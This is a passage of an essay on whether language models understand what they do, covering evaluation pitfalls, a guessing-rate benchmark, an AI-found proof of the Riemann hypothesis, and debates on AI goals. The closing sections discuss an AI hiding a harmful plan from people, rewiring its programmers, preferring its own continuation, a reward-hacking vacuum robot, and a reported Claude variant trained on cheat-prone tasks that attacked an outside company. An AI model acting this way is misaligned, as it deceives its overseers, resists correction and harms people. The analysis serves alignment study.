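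Queloz and Beckmann object to the name because there is something behind the façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own rhyme was bad, so on their polyphonic account it had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when writing. That seems a fair description of the poem, but the exam still fails as a test, because a reader who saw only the definition would have expected a better poem. This also weakens the appeal to fairness in *Nature*, since we can judge a person by a few good answers because we know from long experience what else people who give such answers can do.

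Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with the models of late 2026, and its figures are weak evidence about them. Some related evidence on consistency comes from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which compared models on tests of whether they can keep track of what other people believe. Models that reason before answering did better than most others, and the gap was largest on a test that gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly. Smaller reasoning models trained on the output of larger ones did much worse on that test.

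### Failures that say little about understanding

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers seldom consider whether a language model failed a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They call this mistake auxiliary oversight. A teacher would make the same mistake by concluding that a student who knew her subject but failed an exam because of nerves had never learned it.

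A test can underestimate a language model by requiring an extra skill. If researchers ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, it often does worse than if they compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from using it. A comparison with people can also underestimate models if the conditions are unequal. In one experiment, people beat models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

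A model may also answer wrongly because it has not had enough computation. An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, which said that larger jars were necessary "because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A test that allowed only a few steps would have underestimated its ability.

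A second bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it doesn't use the human method. They would say a network can add if it uses a general procedure, however strange, but not if it uses a table of memorised sums. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the term "anthropodenial" for a similar reluctance to see human-like abilities in other animals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats anthropodenial as the opposite error to seeing human traits in a machine too readily.

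Someone who wants to defend a model can always find an obstacle to blame for its failure, so researchers need to test the claim by removing the suspected obstacle, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the failure goes away. They could have done this with GPT-4o's poem by letting the model write a draft and revise it.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test of whether GPT-3.5 could predict a character's beliefs. The character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate if she couldn't see inside. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognise that her belief would be different. Other researchers later found that many errors of this kind disappeared if the story spelled out what such a change implied, for example that she could see the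 popcorn. The model could apparently work out what she would believe once it was told what she could see. This is a good defence of its grasp of beliefs, but it doesn't fully excuse the failure, because realising that people can see into a transparent bag also takes understanding, which small children have.

### Knowing when one does not know

Another commenter on the Daily Nous page observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be weak, whereas a language model's mistakes come without warning. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of something close to this. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models may decline to answer. The firm calculates

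guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

and calls the result the "hallucination rate". It is the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. The firm's reports from October and November 2026 and its current rankings show very large differences between leading models. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

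| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

These rates can change quickly. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro guessed 88% of the time on a previous version of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

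A model with a higher guessing rate is not necessarily less reliable. Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and guesses on half of the other 20. It gives 90 answers, of which 10, or 11%, are wrong. A second model gets 40 right and guesses on only a tenth of the other 60. It gives 46 answers, of which 6, or 13%, are wrong. Real models show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67, which is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. It gets 79% right, so it must answer about 12% incorrectly, which means it guesses on more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. About 13% of its answers are therefore wrong.

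Knowing the limits of a method is part of understanding it, because comprehension includes correcting errors and coping with new cases, and nobody can do that well without some sense of where the method stops working. Skemp's boy used his rule for division because he didn't know what limited it to multiplication. Knowing the limits of one's memory is a different matter, and the questions in this test are mainly factual. A historian who misremembers the date of a minor treaty may understand very well why the treaty failed.

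A model that guesses may still be able to tell that it is guessing. Most AI tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. A low guessing rate doesn't prove much either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of only 8%, and a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. The guessing rate is useful to anyone who relies on a model for facts, but it is weak evidence for or against comprehension.

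### What a correct answer leaves open

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model suggested visual disturbances. That is a good answer because the patient probably has preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. The model might have identified the disease and recalled its other symptoms, or it might have given the same answer simply because the phrase "visual disturbances" often appears near the other words in medical texts.

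Queloz and Beckmann explain that the researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that the symptoms activated a representation of preeclampsia, which then activated representations of its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis, trouble with the bile ducts. So in this case the model did use a representation of the disease to reach its answer.

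In another study, the small model GPT-2 learned to reliably tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It relied partly on actors' names, because some names appeared mostly in positive reviews in its training data and others mostly in negative ones. Replacing one name with another often reversed its classification.

Correct answers in ordinary cases reveal little about whether a model uses a sound method or a shortcut. Suppose the sound method is right 99% of the time, while the shortcut is right in 95% of ordinary cases but only 10% of unusual ones. A correct answer in an ordinary case multiplies the odds in favour of the sound method by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. A correct answer in an unusual case multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.10, or 9.9. If the cases are independent, a hundred ordinary successes multiply the odds by about 62, while two unusual ones multiply them by about 98. A few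 well-chosen unusual questions can therefore be better evidence of how a model works than a benchmark with thousands of questions that resemble one another.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous evidence of what a model understands. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some of its routes made sense only if streets ran in impossible directions, and it did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it was far from learning the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague have since recovered an accurate map from the network's internal activity. On difficult routes, the network represents its position on the map too weakly, so it can lose track of where it is and make an illegal turn. Someone who saw only the turns could not have told whether the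 network had a bad map or had lost its place on an accurate one.

### Whether trust requires the idea of understanding

Some people who use these models regard all this as idle, because they care only whether the output is good. Others say that a language model does nothing except match patterns, so the question of understanding never arises. Queloz and Beckmann argue that neither attitude survives a decision about whether to trust a particular answer. Their argument runs as follows:

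1. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model has to decide how far to rely on it. A judge with a machine's sentencing recommendation is in the same position.
2. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because it applies equally to a brilliant diagnosis and an absurd one.
3. Calling the model a pattern-matcher doesn't help either, because some pattern-matching deserves trust and some doesn't.
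4. The kind that deserves trust follows the real structure of the subject, such as what causes the disease and what the disease causes.
5. To separate this kind from the rest is to draw the old distinction between understanding and parroting in different words.

The steps hold up well when a case is unusual and the doctor cannot check the answer. In routine cases a long track record is enough, which is why people trust blood tests without supposing that the tests understand anything.

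Someone who thinks models only match patterns could also accept all five steps and still avoid the word "understanding", because it suggests things the argument doesn't depend on, such as conscious experience and the ability to take responsibility for advice. Any other term they chose for what the argument establishes would mean only functional understanding. Salvaggio could agree that some models follow the structure of a subject better than others, and still object to the word because of what the public will infer from it. Queloz and Beckmann themselves say that the ordinary concept needs changing before it fits machines.

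Understanding isn't enough for trust, either. A swindler may understand finance better than an honest adviser, and a model that has diagnosed the patient correctly might still tell the doctor what she seems to want to hear. The doctor needs to know that the model's understanding of the disease determines what it tells her. This is roughly what Queloz and Beckmann mean by the hold of a model's understanding on its output.

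She can't trace the model's circuits between appointments, but she can do some of what they recommend for people without such tools. She can reword the case in a way that should make no difference and check whether the diagnosis stays the same, then change a symptom that should matter and check whether the diagnosis changes as it should. If the model passes, she has some evidence that its diagnosis depends on the disease rather than the wording, though a few such trials can't rule out every shortcut.

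All of this is necessary because a diagnosis is hard to check on the spot. If a computer can verify every line of an answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, people can rely on the result without deciding whether the machine that found it understood anything.

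## The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found it with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and no paper came with it. Computers soon confirmed that it was correct, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Shortly before the release, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

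### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula predicts roughly how many there are below any limit. Below one million it predicts 78,628. There are actually 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for any limit *x* above about 2,700 the error is always less than

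√*x* × ln(*x*) ÷ 8π

For one million, this comes to about 550.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and which he extended to complex numbers. These have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Apart from some well-understood zeros, the function is zero at infinitely many points, and each adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to *x*. The wave from a zero at *a* + *bi* grows like *x*^*a*. The hypothesis is that *a* is exactly ½ for all of these zeros, which would put them all on one line and mean that no wave grows faster than the square root of *x*. A single zero with *a* = 0.9 would eventually cause far larger errors.

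*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version, which gives similar bounds on the distribution of narrower groups of primes, such as those that end in 7.

### How computers checked the proof

A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found, but mistakes are still possible elsewhere. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether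 it proves that statement or a subtly different one, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, answers all four. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the one in Mathlib. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One took 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

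The proof is therefore about as certain as any in mathematics. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The institute's president said the prize rules dated from before AI.

### The page count and a rival draft

Alpöge's announcement mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure. A few days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him saying "I find big number extremely hilarious" and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Forshaw's article still had the old figure on 4 December.

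On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI on a different proof of the generalised hypothesis. Vakil had planned to wait another year. Torres reports that within about eight hours Vakil added a note saying several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

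In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) says it was a bad idea for Vakil to post the draft, because it led the press to describe a battle between humans and machines. Persiflage also warns against relying on the AI objections, since chatbots often present easily fixable errors as serious. People can read Masullo's long argument, but nobody has confirmed it yet.

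### The argument in outline

Alpöge's proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. That version concerns equations in finite number systems, such as the clock with 113 hours, and limits how many solutions they can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, several times over, in the way that (*x* − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If there are *N* solutions and the polynomial is zero *m* times over at each, then

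*N* × *m* ≤ *d*, so *N* ≤ *d* ÷ *m*

The more repeats he could get for a given degree, the tighter the limit.

Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. Maier explains that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for getting round this, which was to imitate the repeats with a long chain of "theta lifts", constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, so a sum over primes up to one million would need about a thousand.

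Outside readers had mapped the argument within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes three stages:

1. The chains of lifts give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

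The last two stages use well-understood mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

### Whether people understand the proof

In August 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao had warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, argues that solving a problem has five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. Mathematicians used to be able to reward the first stage and expect the rest to follow. Tao thinks AI will separate the stages, because it produces proofs faster than people can absorb them.

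The Riemann proof had completed the first two stages by 21 November. In a blog post from the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last.

Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Tao, had taken a similar position in September in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives a historical example. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations. Évariste Galois then explained why in terms of the symmetries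 of an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and argue that a proof should be intelligible. They say a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle go through it themselves. For that, the proof has to contain ideas that people can grasp and share.

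This seems right about what mathematicians want from proofs, but less convincing about what justifies belief in a theorem. Anyone with a large enough computer can run the checkers on Alpöge's code instead of taking his word for it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. By that standard, the Lean proof is better than most proofs in journals. The hypothesis is true whether or not the Lean proof deserves the name "proof", which is partly a question about words.

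The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because an author can now have a proof without understanding it, and throwing a correct proof away would help nobody. One reader of the post pointed out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, which fills thousands of pages by many authors. The comparison is fair as far as length goes, but each part of that proof had an author who understood it.

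Others expect the understanding to come later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks distilling the ideas will take years, according to Torres, while Alpöge expects the argument to become far simpler soon. "Now the work on RH can begin," Persiflage concludes. Mathematicians have learned from a machine's proof before. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, people used the disproof's ideas to solve an unrelated problem, according to the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*.

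The work on the Riemann proof has already started. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that Michael Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It is an unfinished draft that derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements it does not prove. Readers have to be careful with such a guide, because Lean has checked the code and not the prose. Torres describes a study of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The study found that the written argument did not correspond to the Lean version.

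A readable text might also teach less than we would hope. Tao points out that when people write up a proof, they usually reveal which parts they found hard, for instance through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas only briefly. If developers train models to avoid this fault, the proofs may read so smoothly that every step looks equally easy.

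### How machines prove Euclid's theorems

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for systematic differences between human and machine proofs. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only his basic assumptions and definitions and any earlier propositions. The models could not see the human proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

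For each proposition, the researchers compared what the model cited with what Euclid's proof cites in Thomas Heath's English translation. Their measure was

similarity = items that both proofs cite ÷ items that at least one of them cites

If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C, D and E, they share 2 of 5 citations, so the similarity is 0.4. Opus's proofs had an average similarity of 0.68 to one another, but 0.37 to the human proofs. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up", because the models tended to reconstruct arguments from the foundations where Euclid would cite an earlier theorem.

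Some of this difference comes from the set-up. The researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Heath's text leaves many definitions unstated. A separate copy of the model also worked on each proposition, with no memory of proving the others, so it had less reason to treat earlier theorems as familiar tools. Most of the proofs also differed little in substance. In the Opus runs, 68% followed the same logical path as the human proof at a different level of detail, and 27% took a different path.

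The study helps explain why people find machine proofs tiring to read, but it gives little evidence about whether the models understand geometry. A student who rebuilds a theorem from the axioms may understand it better than one who cites it by number.

### Whether Claude understands the proof

People's difficulty with the proof is no evidence that Claude doesn't understand it. A lecturer may understand a proof that nobody in the class can follow. People can also understand a result when the machine that produced it does not. Anyone who knows about carrying understands why a pocket calculator's answer is right, but the calculator doesn't. Commentators who say that "nobody" understands the Riemann proof usually mean that no person does, which leaves open whether Claude does.

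One could start by asking whether Claude can explain its ideas. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Dozens of its suggestions left him in awe, including the chain of √*X* lifts. The chain was a specific remedy for a specific obstacle, which one would expect from someone who saw what the obstacle was. But this account comes from an enthusiastic participant, and it describes a partnership in which an expert chose the problem and the analogy.

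Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's own account of how it found an earlier result, written from the logs of its work without human editing. A model's description of its method may not match what it did, as the case of 36 + 59 showed. An account based on logs is better evidence because the logs contain working that the model wrote down at the time, though nobody has independently verified the mathematics in this account.

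Shortening the proof is another test. Volunteers first tried to automatically delete code that the final theorems did not use. They could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and some colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and another has about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers. Rubinstein checked the shorter one and found that it proves exactly the same theorems.

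On Wilkenfeld's compression account, this is evidence of understanding. Automatic trimming failed, which suggests that the rewrite required reorganising the argument, and that is hard to do without some grasp of which parts depend on which. The evidence is weaker because it is unclear how much of the reorganising Claude did and how much its human colleagues did. Some of the saving may also come from writing the same steps more concisely.

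A sceptic could say that Claude tried things until Lean accepted them, and Lean's checking does make a great deal of trial and error possible. The original code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, the smaller results on which a proof depends. Because Lean can check them one at a time, a thousand attempts at each would come to about 800 million, which a large company could afford. If Lean could only check the finished proof, the attempts would multiply to 1,000^819,000, or 10^2,457,000. But Lean only confirms that a lemma is true, not that it helps prove the hypothesis, so someone or something had to choose 819,000 that together prove it.

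A much shorter result from July 2026 makes the role of search easier to judge. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map multiplies all areas by the same factor, 1, and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that any polynomial map with a constant, non-zero factor can be undone in this way. A counterexample found with Claude Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample takes only the ordinary algebra needed to work out the factor, confirm that it is constant, and find two points that the map sends to the same place.

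In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao judged it highly unlikely that Fable found the counterexample by brute force. Three polynomials in three variables, of degree 5 or less, have 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁶⁸ maps to try, or about 10⁸⁰. Fable must have used some structure in the problem to narrow the search, but the counterexample doesn't show what that structure was. People can verify every step of this result in minutes and still have to work out why such a map exists. The length of a proof therefore doesn't settle whether it is understood, since people may not understand a short one and a machine may understand a long one.

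Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, sees a different gap. In June 2026 he told Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that the models were weak at understanding "why it is that we're doing what we're doing", because they have no broader agenda. The Riemann proof came later but does not refute him, because Claude did not choose the problem. Alpöge did, and had wanted to solve it since his student days. However, Bubeck's "why" is about the purpose of the work, and someone can understand exactly why a theorem is true without knowing what to prove next.

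The most informative test would be to change the problem. Alpöge's method also covers the generalised hypothesis, so it extends beyond zeta, but to closely related functions. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares many of zeta's properties, including the symmetry of its zeros, but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail for that function. Someone who understood Alpöge's proof could say which step fails and which property of zeta that step needs. Mathematicians could ask Claude to identify both and check its answer against the code.

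## The superintelligence that takes instructions literally

Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis for Claude, and the formal statement in Lean left no doubt about what would count as success. People can rarely state what they want so exactly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels, and which concludes that it should reduce the human population to zero. (This would be a poor plan even on its own terms, since much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries.)

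Russell's machine is dumb in that it is foolish about goals. Critics reply that it would also have to lack understanding, and that nothing so obtuse could be smarter than people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, objects to Russell imagining a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything but has no common sense.

Some existing machines do take instructions literally. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, also by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper, and it learned to drive backwards. But a vacuum cleaner doesn't understand what furniture is or why anyone would mind it being hit, so its mistakes are little evidence of how a machine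 that understands people would behave.

### The argument from common sense

At a public debate in 2023, Mitchell said that the climate example commits "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". Seth Herd, who quotes her in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, traces the phrase to Richard Loosemore, who was using it by 2012. In steps, her argument is:

1. A superintelligence would understand people at least as well as people do.
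2. Anyone who understands people knows that those who ask for a better climate want to be alive to enjoy it.
3. A machine that removed the people could not have known this.
4. So that machine would not be a superintelligence.

Mitchell had made a similar argument in an earlier debate with Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she said that a machine that used up all the universe's energy on a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have.

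A superintelligence that had to get past human resistance would need to predict what people would do. So it is not very convincing to object that it might have a blind spot about people because it only has to exceed humans in *virtually* all domains. It is doubtful, though, that a machine that removes people must have failed to understand what they wanted.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, has a different argument, which is about logical consistency and not common sense. His main example is an AI that has to maximise human happiness and plans to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The programmers object. Loosemore reasons as follows:

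1. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. Its probabilities contain errors, it has to cut its searches short, and its designers make mistakes.
2. The programmers' objection is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.
3. To carry on regardless, the machine would have to treat its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
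4. The machine would then be acting on a doctrine that it knew to be false, and no coherent superintelligence could tolerate that.

He expects that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He also thinks the frightening examples all assume one kind of AI, which reasons with explicit statements and maximises an explicit score. He favours instead a network in which many weak constraints act together, so that no single badly written goal can dominate. He says that no working general intelligence is of the first kind, while about seven billion people are examples of the second.

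### Knowing what someone wants and wanting it

The standard reply to Mitchell is that knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it. Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish. An employee who hangs up on difficult customers knows that the company wants him to help them, so explaining this to him again would not change what he does. A climate machine could likewise predict that its plan would horrify everyone, and use that prediction only to hide the plan.

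The same reply works against Loosemore, with a qualification. The programmers' objection may show that they wrote the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that the machine has miscalculated how to achieve the goal it has. The machine could agree that they made a mistake and still have no reason to correct it. It can doubt any of its beliefs and keep its goal without contradiction, because a goal isn't a belief. But if its goal is to do what the programmers meant, their objection is evidence about the goal itself, and a machine that ignored it would be reasoning badly. So Loosemore's argument holds for machines with that goal, which programmers would still have to build in.

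An older dispute, which Loosemore recounts, shows how a machine could have the right knowledge outside the part that defines its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagined developers training a neural network to recognise smiling faces and using it to define a powerful AI's goal. The AI might then fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

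Hibbard's reply assumes that whatever the AI knows is available to the part that sets its goals. An AI could use an excellent concept of a human face to predict and persuade people, while a cruder network, trained without examples of molecular smiles, scored its plans. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the good concept would have no hold on the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky also considered adding a rule that the AI must satisfy its programmers, and pointed out that the AI might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult people *before* acting would rewire them first. This is a good question, since a rule about what to do first differs from a quantity to maximise. But the rule would need to cover every way of influencing the programmers' answer, including ordinary persuasion.

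Herd accepts that understanding does not give a machine the right goals, but argues that developers can use its understanding to set them. Early writers on AI safety feared that a machine might become superhuman quickly and unpredictably once it started learning. Developers would then have to set its goals before it knew anything, so its knowledge couldn't help them. Neural networks have turned out to improve more gradually, so developers can pause training when a system knows a good deal about people but is not yet dangerous, and attach its goals to concepts it has already learned.

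Herd gives three examples:

- Developers can train a language model on people's judgements about which answers are better. A limited number of judgements goes a long way, because the model already has concepts such as politeness and harm.
- They can state an agent's goals in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them sensibly.
- The researcher Steven Byrnes proposes getting a system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, recording which units become active, and then setting the part of the system that evaluates plans to favour that activity.

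Herd thinks Mitchell was wrong to call the climate example a fallacy but right that understanding helps. He admits that these methods would give only a loose match with human values, and that the match might not last as the system kept learning. Herd also reports that Loosemore himself came to a similar conclusion, that doing what people mean isn't automatic but a machine that infers intentions and checks with its makers is not implausible.

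Mitchell's deeper objection is that nobody will be able to insert a goal into a general intelligence. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that a machine's goals would have to develop, like ours, from living in a society. In 2019 she admitted that she could not prove this. She cited Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979 that a thinking computer would "perhaps not" be able to add fast, because its thoughts would have no access to the circuits underneath.

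Hofstadter's guess was a good one. Claude 3.5 Haiku ran on chips that add almost without error, but it computed 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Mitchell was also partly right about goals, since language models learn many human norms from text, and nobody writes the models' aims as a formula. However, the models acquired much common sense without growing up in a society, and developers can change their behaviour with further training. This suggests that knowledge and goals are easier to separate than she thought.

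### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this separation in his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, there could be an agent at nearly every point. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to be stupid.

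An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* as a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. His second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals. Staying in operation, for instance, is useful both for making paper clips and for curing diseases, since a robot, as Russell puts it, "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Acquiring resources is also useful for both.

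Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at working out how to achieve goals, and on that definition the thesis is hard to deny. AIXI pursues whatever earns reward, so if someone swapped the rewards for good and bad outcomes, it would seek the bad ones just as skilfully. There is also some evidence from real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic described a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. In a simulated exercise, this variant attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. The variant presumably knew much the same things as ordinary Opus 4.8. The experiment shows that training can change what a model is willing to do without making it stupid, though this is a long way from showing that *any* goal is possible.

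The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It doesn't imply that goals are random or that a bad one is likely, because people will try to give their machines good goals. Predicting a bad goal also requires a reason to think these efforts will fail.

### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that it can support the usual argument for existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

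1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The premise about goals concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal without ever questioning the goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion does not follow. They then ask whether both premises would be true if the word had either one of these meanings throughout.

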